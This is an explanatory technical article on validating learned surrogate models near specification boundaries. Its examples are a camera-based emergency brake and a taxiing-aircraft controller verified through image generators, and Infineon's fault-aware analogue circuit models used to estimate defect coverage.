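# Validating learned surrogate models of AI components near specification boundaries

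## What a surrogate of an AI component is and why the specification boundary matters

Many machines now contain learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules an engineer wrote. Examples are a neural network that picks out pedestrians in a video image and one that estimates the distance to the next car. To find out whether such a machine is safe, engineers often build a surrogate instead of testing or analysing the component directly. A surrogate is an approximate model, usually fitted to data, that stands in for the component or for the component together with its sensor. Engineers then check the surrogate against a specification, which states the conditions under which the component must work and the requirements it must meet under those conditions.

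Whether a finding about the surrogate also holds for the component depends on how closely the two agree, above all in situations where the component goes from working to failing.

*Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020), for example, describes an automatic emergency brake built in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A neural network estimates the distance to the nearest obstacle from camera images. A second learned component, the controller, uses that estimate and the car's speed to set the braking force twenty times a second. The car approaches a stopped vehicle from about 100 m away at 90 to 100 km/h and should stop between 1 m and 3 m short of it.

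The distance network was trained on 8,160 images with the simulator's rain setting between 0 and 20 on a scale of 0 to 100. On new images of the same kind, its estimates were off by 0.56 m on average. In one run under these conditions, the car started at 96.84 km/h and stopped after seven seconds with 1.98 m to spare. In another run, the rain setting rose above 20, the error grew to almost 11 m, and the car hit the vehicle ahead. Rain in this simulator affects only the images, not tyre grip, so the distance network's error caused the collision.

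The brake works in a closed loop. Each estimate changes the braking, which changes the car's position and therefore the next image.

### Why engineers replace the original

One reason is computing time. A seven-second run takes 140 camera frames, each of which the simulator has to render and the network has to process. A million runs means 140 million frames. At the roughly 4 milliseconds per frame that Cai and Koutsoukos measured for their learned parts, those parts alone would need more than six days on one machine, not counting rendering, and their networks were small. Developers also have to repeat the runs. *GAS* (2022), which presents a method for building surrogates of whole vehicle systems, notes that perception and control components change rapidly during development and aims to address the constant re-testing this requires. *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception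 Tasks in Simulation* (2021) describes a way to avoid both rendering images and running the perception network. A simulator that needs little computation passes a short description of the scene to a surrogate, which approximates the network's output.

The other reason is that nobody can write the original down in a form that a verification tool accepts. Such a tool tries to prove that a property holds for every input in a set, including inputs that no one has tried. The network itself is no obstacle in principle, since it is a long formula. The trouble is the set of inputs. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, write one step of the loop as

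next state = D(x, C(P(x, e)))

where x is the current state (distance and speed), e is everything else in the scene, P is the camera that turns the two into an image, C is the network that turns the image into a braking force, and D is the physics of the car. There is no known mathematical description of P, because there is none of all the images that a camera might take of a car 5 m ahead, in any weather, with any paint and any background. They therefore replace P with an image generator, a network trained to produce a plausible image for a given distance. The generator and C together then form a surrogate for the component with its sensor.

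This makes the problem much smaller. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), which analyses a brake of the same design, each input has 1,025 entries, one for each pixel of a 32-by-32 greyscale frame and one for the speed. In *Closing the Loop* (2026), the combined network takes only distance, speed and four further numbers, each between −0.01 and 0.01, that represent all the variation in the scene. However, a proof now covers only the images this generator can produce, and Cai and colleagues state that safety on those images does not guarantee safety in the real world.

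### The operating boundary and the failure boundary

A specification states operating conditions and requirements, and the term "specification boundary" covers a boundary for each. The operating boundary is the edge of the stated operating conditions. Inputs inside it are in-spec and inputs outside it are out-of-spec, whether or not the component handles them well. The failure boundary is the set of inputs or states at which behaviour changes from meeting a requirement to violating it. People set the operating boundary when they write the specification, but they have to find the failure boundary because it depends on how the system behaves.

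The US rules for automatic emergency braking are an example of the first kind. The federal standard, published in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), applies to vehicles of up to 4,536 kg. National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* lists its main requirements: full avoidance of a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph (100 km/h), detection of pedestrians in daylight and darkness, and automatic braking at up to 90 mph when a collision with a vehicle is imminent. Those speeds and light conditions are publicly available operating conditions.

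The failure boundary depends on physics, the component and the requirement. With the constants given in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, full braking slows the car by about 7.9 m/s every second, so a car at 96.84 km/h needs about 46 m to stop. Within that distance, even a perfect distance network cannot prevent a collision. Beyond it, the outcome depends on the network's estimates. A network that overestimates distances pushes the failure boundary outwards, as does a stricter requirement. The run that ended with 1.98 m to spare satisfies the requirement used by Cai and colleagues, which is only that the distance never reach zero while the car is moving. It would violate the requirement in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025), where the car must stay at least 5 m from the obstacle.

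Two other edges are easy to mistake for these. One is the edge of the training data, which in the simulated brake lies at a rain setting of 20. A manufacturer could train up to 20 and promise a working brake up to 40. Rain at 30 would then be within the specification but unlike anything in the training set. Inputs outside the training data also don't always cause a failure. Cai and Koutsoukos tested a learned steering controller on 105 simulated drives with misleading lines painted on the road. Their detector flagged the images as unlike the training data in all 105 drives, but the car crashed in only 69.

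The other boundary is a classifier's decision boundary, where its output switches from one label to another, say from "obstacle" to "no obstacle". A network that outputs a distance in metres has no decision boundary, but the brake that uses it still has a failure boundary. Crossing a classifier's decision boundary may not affect whether the whole system fails. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (2017) examines a brake with a radar that measures distance up to 30 m and a camera with an image classifier that warns of obstacles farther away. It analyses the brake once with an optimistic stand-in for the classifier and once with a pessimistic one. The classifier's answer can decide the outcome where the two analyses disagree, so the search for wrong labels that make the whole system fail can be limited to those cases.

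Suppose the maker of the simulated brake promises that it works at speeds up to 100 km/h and rain settings up to 20, and the requirement is to stop before the distance reaches zero. The brake can meet or fail this requirement both inside and outside the promised range.

| | Requirement met | Requirement violated |
|---|---|---|
| **In-spec input** | At 96.84 km/h in light rain, the car stops with 1.98 m to spare (a run by Cai and Koutsoukos). | In light rain, a dark car blends into the road surface; the network overestimates the distance and the car brakes too late (invented case). |
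| **Out-of-spec input** | At a rain setting of 30 the estimates come out 1 m too short; the car brakes early and stops safely (invented case). | The rain setting passes 20, the error reaches almost 11 m and the car collides (a run by Cai and Koutsoukos). |

The in-spec collision is a defect of the brake, while the out-of-spec collision points to a failure in whatever should have prevented reliance on the brake in such rain. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) recommends a detector that identifies when a system has left its operating conditions, and adds that a learned detector will make errors too.

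In-spec failures are a practical problem. On 24 November 2026, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, proposed postponing the main deadline of its automatic emergency braking standard from 2029 to 2031. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that the agency cited tests in which current systems struggled at high speeds and in low light, both of which the standard covers.

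A brake also has to meet more than one requirement. Land Line's *NHTSA* reports truckers' accounts of brakes that activated at the shadow of an overpass, and a federal investigation into 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle on the road. A truck that does this hits nothing, so it meets the requirement to avoid collisions but violates the requirement not to brake without cause. The table therefore needs a separate copy for each requirement.

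### Why the specification is usually partial

Jin, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *AutoSpec*, define a specification for a network as a pair of conditions, one on the input and one on the output, such that whenever an input satisfies the first, the output must satisfy the second. Such a specification is easy to write for the whole car. For the distance network, it would have to begin "if the image shows a car 20 m ahead", and nobody knows how to express that as a condition on pixels. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, remark that if anyone could, machine learning would be unnecessary, because the condition would already be a working detector.

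In practice, training examples make up much of the specification. The National Academies conclude that the specification "will always be incomplete" because no one can collect data for every combination of inputs, and that safety then depends on assuming smoothness, meaning that the right answer between two training examples should lie between their labels. Jin and colleagues find that conditions written by experts also leave large parts of the input space unverified.

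Xie and colleagues propose using a second network, which they call a specification network, to express the missing condition. In their example, a driving network must decelerate at stop signs, so a separate network is trained to recognise them. The requirement becomes "if the second network detects a stop sign, the first must output 'decelerate'". A verification tool can handle this requirement because both halves are now formulas. They advise training the second network on different data, and preferably with a different architecture, so that the two do not make the same mistakes.

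The required behavior remains undefined on every image that the specification network gets wrong. If it misses a snow-covered stop sign, the requirement does not apply to the driving network on that image, and the driving network passes. If the two networks disagree, the disagreement alone does not show which one is wrong. The same paper offers a way to confine the check to realistic images, using an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it. Images that it reconstructs badly are treated as foreign to the data and excluded from the requirement. But in the emergency-brake experiments of Cai and Koutsoukos, an ordinary roadside speed-limit sign in light rain was enough to spoil the reconstruction. With a strict threshold, the requirement would not apply to the emergency brake on that stretch of road.

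Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, use a neuron activation pattern as the input condition. The pattern records which neurons are nearly always active and which are nearly always inactive for images of one class. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, they took the neurons that were either active or inactive in at least 99% of the training images of the digit 1, and proved that every possible input with that pattern gets the label 1. The pattern covers 959 of the 1,135 test images of that digit, or 84%. The usual method, which certifies a small neighbourhood around each training image, covered none of the test images.

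The other 16% fall into the "unspecified region", where there is no guarantee. If the pattern is loosened to cover 99% of the images, the proof fails because inputs with other labels also fit the pattern. The proof also covers only what the network outputs. The paper shows a test image labelled 7 that fits a verified pattern for the digit 1, contrary to its label. The pattern also refers to particular neurons of one network. A surrogate has different neurons, or none, so an engineer cannot check it against such a specification.

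### When a small discrepancy reverses the verdict

The discrepancy is the surrogate's output minus the original component's output on the same input, not the component's own error. If an obstacle is 30 m away, the component estimates 32 m and the surrogate gives 30 m, the discrepancy is −2 m. The surrogate's distance is correct, but it is a bad surrogate because it should reproduce the component's mistakes. A surrogate that always gave the true distance would never reveal a collision caused by the component.

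Xie and colleagues tried to prove that pairs of small image classifiers, trained for the same task, agree to within a fixed tolerance on every possible input. Their tool found a counterexample every time. The result is less damning than it sounds, because the networks were not trained to agree with each other and "every possible input" includes images of pure noise. Still, some discrepancy is to be expected in any surrogate, often because of what it leaves out. The braking surrogate in *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control* (2019) keeps only distance and speed, while the simulator it replaces also varies the colour and orientation of the broken-down car and the speed of the surrounding traffic. The component may therefore give many different estimates for scenes with the same distance and speed, which the surrogate cannot distinguish.

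How much this matters depends on the safety margin, a number that is positive when a requirement is met, negative when it is violated and zero on the failure boundary. For the brake, the margin can be the distance between the car and the obstacle when the car stops. If the car hits the obstacle, the margin can be the distance it would have travelled past that point on a clear road, counted as negative.

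If a surrogate's distance estimates are always 0.3 m shorter than the component's, the car brakes slightly earlier and stops about 0.3 m farther from the obstacle. In the run that ended 1.98 m short, the surrogate predicts a gap of about 2.3 m, and the verdict is the same. In another run, the component stops the car 0.2 m too far forward, causing a light collision, while the surrogate predicts a stop 0.1 m short of the obstacle. The discrepancy is no larger than in the first run, but the verdict changes from violated to met.

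A false-safe error occurs when the surrogate meets the requirement but the original component violates it. A false alarm occurs when the surrogate violates the requirement but the original meets it. A truck braking at a shadow is therefore not a false alarm in this sense, but a real failure of the component. A surrogate that gives longer distances than the component tends towards false alarms, while one that gives shorter distances tends towards false-safe errors, even though shorter distances sound more cautious. An engineer can uncover a false alarm by re-running the suspected failure once on the original, but a false-safe error gives no one a reason to check.

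More generally, if the discrepancy can shift the safety margin by at most some amount, the surrogate's verdict is reliable wherever the size of its own margin exceeds that amount, whether that margin is positive or negative. Wrong verdicts can occur only in a band around the failure boundary. A surrogate can therefore be inaccurate over most of its range and still give the right verdicts, and a low average error does not rule out wrong verdicts near the boundary.

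The width of that band is hard to guess from single images because the system runs in a closed loop. At 96.84 km/h the car travels about 1.3 m between frames. If the brake applies full force once the estimated distance falls below a threshold, a discrepancy of a few centimetres can shift the start of braking by one frame. The stopping point then moves by 1.3 m, more than half the width of the 1-to-3 m zone in which the car should stop.

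## The model from electronics: surrogates of circuit blocks that include faulty inputs

Chip makers also use surrogates, and Infineon, a German manufacturer, has patented a way to build them from data both inside and outside the specification. Its engineers want to know how well a factory test catches damaged chips. A damaged part of a chip often sends the next part inputs the designer never planned for, so a surrogate that is accurate only for normal inputs is of little use here.

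The circuits are analogue, meaning their voltages and currents can take any value in a range. Engineers divide them into blocks, such as amplifiers and oscillators, each made of transistors and other small devices. After production, a test program measures several quantities on every chip and rejects any chip with a measurement outside its limits. A damaged chip can still pass if the damage changes nothing that the program measures. *Analog Defect Injection and Fault Simulation Techniques*, a review of 79 papers by Azam, Dall'Ora and colleagues, uses "defect" for the unwanted physical change and "fault" for the faulty behaviour it may cause.

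### Analogue defect simulation

To learn how many defects a test program would catch, engineers damage a simulated copy of the circuit, one defect at a time. Sokar, Haerle and colleagues (2021), in *Fault Aware Analog Model (FAAM)*, the Infineon patent, describe the procedure. Engineers first list the possible defects. Some break a connection (an open circuit) or join two points that should be separate (a short circuit), while others shift a property such as the area of a transistor. The engineers then insert one defect, simulate the circuit, run the test program on the simulated chip and start again with the next defect. A defect counts as detected if at least one measured performance leaves its limits. In its simplest form, the result is a fraction:

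defect coverage = defects detected / defects simulated

A program that detects 900 of 1,000 simulated defects has a coverage of 90%. (For neural networks, the nearest counterpart to an injected defect is a deliberately altered network.)

A test program's defect coverage depends on how engineers model each defect. They usually model a short as a small resistor between two terminals, but Azam and colleagues report that the draft industry standard suggested values from a few milliohms to 20,000 ohms. A 20,000-ohm connection may hardly disturb a circuit that a 10-ohm one would disable, so the same test program's coverage can change with the resistance chosen.

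The main difficulty is simulation time. A transistor with three terminals can have three opens and three shorts, and Sokar and colleagues write that a modern analogue circuit can contain hundreds of thousands of transistors and that one simulation can take more than ten hours. *Fault Effect Propagation using Verilog-A for Analog Test Coverage* (Prabhakaran, Sokar and Mejri, 2018), a set of Infineon conference slides, describes a power switch with about 100,000 transistors and over 50,000 possible defects, even after the engineers had excluded all the digital parts and some complex blocks. Simulating every defect at roughly eight hours each would take 400,000 hours, or about 45 years, and more than a year even with 40 simulations running in parallel.

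### Why hand-written block models fail

One shortcut is to simulate only the damaged block transistor by transistor and replace the others with simpler models. Designers usually have such models already, because they write them to check that the blocks work together. For an amplifier, the model can be a single equation, Vout = A × Vin, where A is the gain.

Such an equation is accurate for the inputs the amplifier was designed for. Suppose the gain is 10, the supply is 3 V and the input normally stays below 0.2 V, but a defect in the preceding block raises the input to 1 V. The equation then gives an output of 10 V, although a real amplifier of this kind cannot deliver more than about its 3 V supply. The next block in the simulation receives a voltage that could not occur on the chip, and the test program's final measurement may be wrong in either direction.

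Sokar and colleagues list other effects of an upstream defect, such as a low supply voltage, too little bias current (the steady current that keeps a block in its working range), or a reference voltage that oscillates when it should be constant. Designers sometimes add a few such conditions by hand, for instance a missing supply, but covering every combination that way is impractical. Some models stop with an error message when an input is out of range. This is sensible for finding design mistakes but useless in a defect simulation, where the effect of the defect has to travel through all the later blocks to the pin where the tester measures it. Azam and colleagues say the main drawback of mixing detailed and simple models is that a defect in one part of a circuit can push other parts out of their normal operating region.

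### The fault-aware analogue model

Infineon's solution is a surrogate fitted to data from the original circuit block, including data for inputs the block should never receive. Sokar and colleagues call this surrogate a fault-aware analogue model. They call the original block the ground truth, which is either the physical circuit or its most detailed available description, usually at transistor level.

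Engineers first choose the inputs and a range for each. The inputs can include temperature or transistor dimensions as well as voltages and currents. Each range should be wide enough to cover any specification a user might write and any value that a defect in a neighbouring block might produce.

They then choose points within that range. A full grid takes a number of values for each input and combines every value with every other. This is thorough but grows exponentially: 21 values for each of two inputs make 441 points, while 21 values for each of six inputs make almost 86 million. At one second per simulation, six inputs would take over two and a half years. Sokar and colleagues offer three ways to reduce the number:

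- Simple random sampling draws points from the grid by chance.
- Latin hypercube sampling also draws by chance but spreads the points evenly along each input. With 50 points, each input's range is cut into 50 slices and every slice contains exactly one point.
- A sparse grid leaves out most combinations in which several inputs take finely spaced values at once. It needs far fewer points for a similar accuracy, provided the circuit responds smoothly. A circuit that switches abruptly is a poor match for it.

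Next, the engineers run the original at every chosen point, in simulation or in the laboratory, and record the outputs. Laboratory data may need cleaning because measurements contain noise and gaps.

The simpler way to turn these data into a surrogate is to keep the hand-written model and take its parameters from lookup tables. An oscillator model, for example, computes a clock signal from a frequency, a duty cycle (the share of each cycle in which the signal is high) and a phase. The equation stays the same, but three tables supply these numbers for every value of the bias current, including values far outside the specification.

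The other way is to train a general model, anything from a polynomial to a neural network, with no built-in knowledge of the circuit. The engineers train it on 70% to 90% of the data and test it on the rest. They accept the model if its average error on the test data is below a chosen threshold, for which the patent gives no value. Otherwise they change the model or the data and try again. If they try many models against the same test data, they will eventually find one that fits those data by luck.

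Sokar and colleagues also suggest models that output an uncertainty with each prediction, so the simulator can issue a warning when the surrogate is likely to be wrong.

Engineers run the final tests inside the circuit simulator. They can feed the surrogate the same inputs that produced its data, which shows whether anything broke in the transfer to the simulator but little about how the surrogate handles new inputs. They can also run the surrogate and the original circuit block side by side on a common set of inputs. In both cases, they repeat the runs with different time steps and solver settings.

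They also check how much the output moves when an input changes slightly. A simulator finds each voltage through a series of small corrections, and a surrogate whose output jumps between neighbouring inputs can keep those corrections from converging. Passing this check is not evidence that the surrogate is accurate, because some real circuits do change abruptly. A surrogate that smooths out such a change will look more stable than the original but will be wrong where the behaviour switches.

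### The inverter example

The patent illustrates the choice of range with an inverter, a small circuit that turns a high input voltage into a low output voltage and vice versa. With the negative supply fixed at 0 V, two inputs remain, the supply voltage and the input signal. The specification requires a supply of exactly 1 V and a signal between 0 V and 1 V. To include faulty inputs, Sokar and colleagues vary both from −5 V to 5 V.

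They give no step size. If the step were 0.5 V, each input would take 21 values and the full grid would have 441 points. Only three of those points, or 0.7% of the data, would be in-spec: a supply of 1 V with a signal of 0, 0.5 or 1 V.

Suppose an engineer sets aside a random fifth of the points, 88 in all, for testing. In about half of all such splits, the test data contain no in-spec points, so the average error describes only abnormal operation. Even an average over the whole grid would barely reflect errors at the in-spec points. If the surrogate were wrong by 0.5 V, half the signal's range, at all three in-spec points and by 0.01 V everywhere else, its average error would be 0.013 V.

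A finer grid makes this worse. At steps of 0.1 V, 11 of the 10,201 points are in-spec, or 0.1%. The specification allows only one supply voltage, so the in-spec inputs form a short line inside a large square, and as the grid gets finer, the number of points in the square grows faster than the number on the line.

Three points are also too few to show where the inverter switches. Its output drops from high to low somewhere between a signal of 0 V and one of 1 V, perhaps suddenly. A surrogate that interpolates linearly between the three points would replace the drop with a gentle slope. Sokar and colleagues allow for points closer together around chosen values, which would help here. An engineer can also always calculate the in-spec error separately.

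The grid also leaves out some abnormal inputs. Each of its points is a pair of constant voltages, so it cannot represent an oscillating reference voltage, one of the effects Sokar and colleagues want to capture. For blocks whose output depends on earlier inputs, they allow for models with memory. These models need recorded sequences in their original order, which the grid does not contain.

### From the surrogate's coverage to the original's

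A customer wants to know the coverage on the real circuit, but a defect simulation with surrogates yields the coverage on a circuit that is partly made of them. Sokar and colleagues propose a correction. Suppose the test passes a chip if its output voltage lies between a and b. Call the output z in the original circuit and y in the circuit with the surrogate, with the same defect present in both. The two coverages are

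original coverage = Pr(z < a or z > b, given a defect)

surrogate coverage = Pr(y < a or y > b, given a defect)

To get from the second to the first, they calculate the probability that a defect goes undetected in the original:

Pr(undetected) = ∫ from a to b [ ∫ p(z | y) · p(y | defect) dy ] dz

The original coverage is one minus this number. The defect simulation gives p(y | defect), the distribution of the surrogate circuit's outputs over all the injected defects. The term p(z | y) describes how far the original's output z tends to lie from the surrogate's output y. Engineers estimate it from the reference data and the results of training and testing. If the surrogate were perfect, z would always equal y and the two coverages would be the same.

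Suppose there are 100 equally likely defects. In the surrogate circuit, 60 of them push the output outside the limits, 5 of these only just, and another 10 leave it just inside. If the original's output has a 30% chance of lying on the other side of the limit in each of these 15 close cases, and all other verdicts are correct, the expected number of detected defects is 55 + 3.5 + 3 = 61.5. The correction therefore changes the coverage only from 60% to 61.5%, although four or five of the individual verdicts are probably wrong. It also doesn't identify which defects escape the test, which an engineer needs to know to improve it.

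The dangerous error also depends on what the surrogate is for. Here it is the false alarm, whereas in the braking example it was the false-safe error. If the requirement is that the output stays within the limits, a false-safe error means that the surrogate's output stays inside while the original's goes outside. The simulation then records a defect as missed that the real test would catch, which makes the coverage look lower than it is. With a false alarm, the simulation records a defect as caught that the real test will miss, and customers receive damaged chips.

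The correction assumes conditional independence, meaning that once the surrogate's output is known, the presence of a defect provides no further information about the original's output. Sokar and colleagues consider this reasonable because the surrogate is close to the original by construction. But a surrogate that is close for most inputs may not be close for the inputs that defects produce, and the reference data may mix very different situations. For example, an inverter's output is near 0 V both when it receives a normal high signal and when its supply has failed. The surrogate may be accurate in one of these cases and poor in the other, but p(z | y) averages over both. The patent reports no circuit for which both coverages were measured and compared, so how well the correction works in practice is an open question.

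### Speed and accuracy in practice

The best published evidence from Infineon concerns lookup tables. In the paper that accompanies the slides, Prabhakaran, Sokar and Mejri tested a chain of blocks that starts with a bandgap reference, which supplies a steady voltage, and ends with a charge pump, which doubles the supply voltage. They kept the bandgap reference at transistor level, injected 375 defects into it and replaced the later blocks with surrogates. They counted a defect as detected if it changed the average output current by more than 10%.

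By that standard, 36% of the defects were detected. Another 51% changed the current by less than 10%, and 13% had no effect on it. The full run took 2,090 seconds with 40 simulations in parallel, and the paper gives a speed-up of about ten times.

The slides report accuracy "close to 100%". Their formula for accuracy gives the percentage difference between surrogate and original, so the claim presumably means that the difference was close to zero. The reported accuracy also applies to measured quantities such as a frequency or a current, not to the verdicts. With a limit at 10%, a surrogate error of one percentage point can reverse the verdict on any defect that changes the current by between 9% and 11%, and more than half of the defects fell between no change and the limit.

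Prabhakaran and colleagues chose their data differently from the later patent, which covers a wide grid. They first injected the defects into the upstream block, recorded how the next block responded, and filled the tables with those cases, using interpolation for inputs in between. The data therefore covers the inputs that defects actually produce, but each surrogate depends on its neighbours, so the engineers have to repeat the whole process if the surrounding blocks change. The patent's wide range should let other designs reuse the surrogate, but it includes many points that no real defect would ever produce. For example, the supply voltage is reversed in roughly half of the inverter's grid.

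The extra effort was also unnecessary for the roughly 49% of defects that, according to the paper, were either undetectable or produced responses the ordinary hand-written model already covered.

There is less evidence for learned models. Sokar and colleagues describe how to train a neural network on a circuit block but report neither its speed nor its accuracy, so the tenfold speed-up cannot be assumed to apply to networks.

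Learned models could also help find rare failures in a design without defects. Small variations in production can add up until a chip misses its specification. Designers estimate how often this happens with Monte Carlo simulation, which means simulating many random combinations of variations. Azam and colleagues describe methods that generate a large number of combinations but simulate only those most likely to fail or barely pass. A learned surrogate could select these combinations. If one chip in 10,000 fails, a million random combinations contain about 100 failures. A surrogate that picked out 2,000 suspicious combinations, including 95 of the failures, would save the designer 998,000 simulations. The five failures it missed would be false-safe errors. Such a surrogate is attractive because failures are rare, but this also makes it hard to train, since 1,000 random combinations would most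 likely contain no failure to learn from.

### The standard for defect coverage

When Infineon filed its patent in 2020, the industry had no agreed way to count analogue defects. A working group at IEEE, a professional body for electrical engineers that also publishes standards, was drafting one under the name P2427. IEEE approved it as IEEE 2427-2025 on 10 September 2025 (IEEE SA, 2025) and published it on 9 January 2026 (IEEE, 2026). Semiconductor Engineering's *Why Analog And Mixed-Signal Chips Resist Adaptive Test* describes the standard as the first means of quantifying test coverage for these chips. A Siemens product manager told the magazine that, without one, engineers tended to add too many tests to be on the safe side.

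In the Siemens conference talk *Testing A/MS Circuits More Intelligently*, Sunter (2026) summarises the main rules. The standard defines shorts, opens and parametric defects, but companies have to report coverage only for shorts and opens, and only for a typical production process. They may estimate it from a random sample of defects. He notes that full coverage of all defects is impossible and that even full coverage of the detectable ones is difficult. Combinations of small variations are outside the standard's scope, and IEEE SA assigns them to Monte Carlo simulation.

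Being allowed to sample defects weakens the case for surrogates somewhat. With 250 randomly chosen defects and a measured coverage of 85%, the statistical uncertainty is about plus or minus 4 percentage points. For Infineon's power switch, running 250 eight-hour simulations, 40 at a time, would take about two days. The engineers would have to accept a known sampling error, but there would be no surrogate error because they would be simulating the original circuit.

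Sampling is not enough when a single simulation is very slow. Sunter cites an 11-bit analogue-to-digital converter, a circuit that turns a voltage into a number, for which each defect takes five days to simulate. With the same 40 simulations running in parallel, 250 defects would take a month. If surrogates for the undamaged blocks made each simulation ten times faster, all 250 would take about three days.

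Sunter recommends changing the test. His method, analogue scan, adds switches to the circuit so that a tester can feed in simple digital patterns and read digital responses. For the 11-bit converter, it cut the simulation time per defect from five days to 40 seconds and raised the coverage of detectable defects from 52% to 72%. These figures come from an interested party, Siemens, which sells test software. Scan tests also check a circuit's structure rather than its performance, and Sunter still considers conventional tests essential when safety is at stake or the type of defect is unknown.

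Outsiders can check some of these claims. The IEEE P2427 Working Group's *Analogue Benchmark Circuits* are free to download and include five circuits from Infineon, with transistor-level descriptions and specifications. Only the bandgap reference currently comes with a list of defects, because the group withdrew the lists for the other four and plans to regenerate them. Anyone with a simulator can build a surrogate of the bandgap reference, test the surrogate and the original with the same defects, and count the verdicts that differ.

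## How surrogates of AI components are built

An engineer building a surrogate for a camera-based brake has to choose which parts to replace. Some engineers replace only the camera, with a model that turns a state (distance and speed) into an image, and keep the real network. Others replace both the camera and the network with a model that maps the true distance directly to an estimated one. That model can give a probability for each possible estimate, or a range in which the estimate must lie.

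If the real network stays in the loop, the discrepancy comes only from the images, but a verification tool has to cope with the whole network. If the network goes too, the analysis becomes far smaller, but the surrogate has to include every kind of mistake the network makes. (Regression models that predict the safety margin of a whole run replace even more, and engineers use them mainly to search for failures.)

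### Image generators for the real network

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) replaced the camera of a simulated Cessna that steers itself along a runway. The aircraft taxis at 5 m/s with the camera on its right wing. Each picture is shrunk to 8 by 16 grey pixels, and a network uses it to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line (p, in metres) and the angle between its nose and that line (θ, in degrees). A fixed rule then sets the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ.

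The replacement is a conditional generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns p, θ and two random numbers, called latents, into a picture, and the discriminator learns to distinguish generated pictures from real ones. The latents have to account for everything else that can vary, mainly how far along the runway the aircraft is, which determines whether a dash of the centre line is in view. The training data were 10,000 pictures from one 200-metre stretch of one runway, with the aircraft up to 11 m off the centre line and up to 30 degrees off course.

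Most verification tools could not handle the resulting generator, so Katz and colleagues trained a smaller network to replace it, making the smaller network a surrogate of a surrogate. They first trained it against the discriminator, but it seemed to produce only pictures taken between two dashes, a common failure called mode collapse. A proof based on that network would have left out every picture with a dash in the middle. Training the small network to copy the large generator's pictures worked much better.

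To find such gaps, Katz and colleagues had the verification tool search for the closest picture the generator can produce to each training picture. This search detects real pictures that the generator leaves out, but not unrealistic pictures that it adds or anything missing from the training data, such as another runway or a wet one. The first verification results showed that the generator often drew distorted pictures near the ends of the latents' range, which ran from −1 to 1. They then cut the range to ±0.8, which removes 36% of the possible combinations. They report that the match to the training pictures hardly suffered, but the proof now covers fewer pictures.

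The proof divides the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, the tool calculates the range of steering angles over all latents, then uses that range to find the cells the aircraft could be in at the next step. The aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position as long as it is not pointing too far off course, and it settles near the centre line within 16 seconds. In the inconclusive cells, the aircraft is near the runway's edge with its nose pointing outwards and probably has no time to turn.

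Cai and colleagues found that rounding to whole cells makes this method fail on the emergency brake. They divided the states into a 100 by 100 grid of cells, each 0.6 m by 0.3 m/s. A barely moving car 60 m from the obstacle travels at most 1.5 cm in one 0.05-second step. But this moves some states in its cell into the next cell, so the tool treats all of that next cell as reachable, including its far end, 60 cm closer to the obstacle. After about a hundred steps, or five seconds, the reachable cells extend to the obstacle, even though the car is almost stationary. Working one step at a time, the method could not prove any cell safe.

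To fix this, they join the generator, the network and the car's physics over two or three steps into one large network and round only at the end. In the runway example, joining two steps shrank the region where the aircraft settles from 661 cells to 240. In the braking example, simulations had found collisions in 3,463 of the 10,000 cells. Joining two steps proved 384 cells safe, and joining three proved 2,669 safe, which left 3,868 undecided.

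Cai and colleagues also made the brake act less often, so that the car moves farther between steps. This made the brake easier to verify: only 7.4% of the cells stayed undecided at ten decisions a second instead of twenty, and 3.5% at five. But it also performed slightly worse, as the number of cells with collisions rose by 1.7% and 4.4%, respectively. A version with colour images and a transformer, a larger kind of network, left 7.8% undecided at ten decisions a second and took about 3,600 machine-hours.

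### What the latents should stand for

The braking generator's four latents have no physical meaning, so a reader cannot tell whether a proof over their range of ±0.01 covers dusk. In the architecture that Cai and colleagues list, each latent is drawn from a standard normal distribution, where values within ±0.01 occur less than 1% of the time. All four would fall in the verified range about four times in a billion. If they trained the generator this way, the proof covers almost a single fixed image per distance.

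Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, remove the latents. A world model is a network that learns to generate what an environment looks like, and theirs produces exactly one image for each state. They argue that with latents, verification has to cover images that the camera would never take. That objection applies more to the GANs they trained for comparison, whose images vary visibly across their latent range, than to the ±0.01 latent range used by Cai and colleagues.

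Their more useful idea concerns the training. A surrogate camera only has to match the real one in what the controller reacts to, so they minimise

L = L_rec + λ · L_ctrl

L_rec is the error in the generated image, with extra weight on pixels that change the controller's action when covered. L_ctrl is the squared difference between the controller's action on the generated image and its action on the real one. λ, set to 0.1, balances the two terms.

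In one test problem, where a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill, adding the second term reduced the deviation from the car's real path from 3.05% to 0.07% of the range of possible states, although the images became slightly less accurate. On a simulated brake, the deviation fell less, from 5.28% to 4.45%, compared with 5.26% for the GAN. If λ is very large, the images deteriorate badly while the car still behaves correctly, because the surrogate then fits the controller and not the camera. Anyone who retrains the controller would have to rebuild such a surrogate.

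With the same verification tool, the range of safety margins that the tool could not rule out for the brake shrank from an average of 1.83 m with the GAN to 0.48 m. Part of this improvement comes from defining the surrogate to produce one image per state, which leaves less to bound. The tighter result therefore doesn't cover any variation among real camera images taken at the same distance. Geng and colleagues also tried to verify the full problem, with starting distances of 6 to 8 m and varying brake strength, but their best method left 55.6% of the starting conditions undecided after 800 seconds of computing.

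*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, by Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, keeps the latents but ties them to physical quantities. In the colour version of the brake, the only latent is the height of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees. A proof over that range covers every height of the sun, to the extent that the model draws it correctly.
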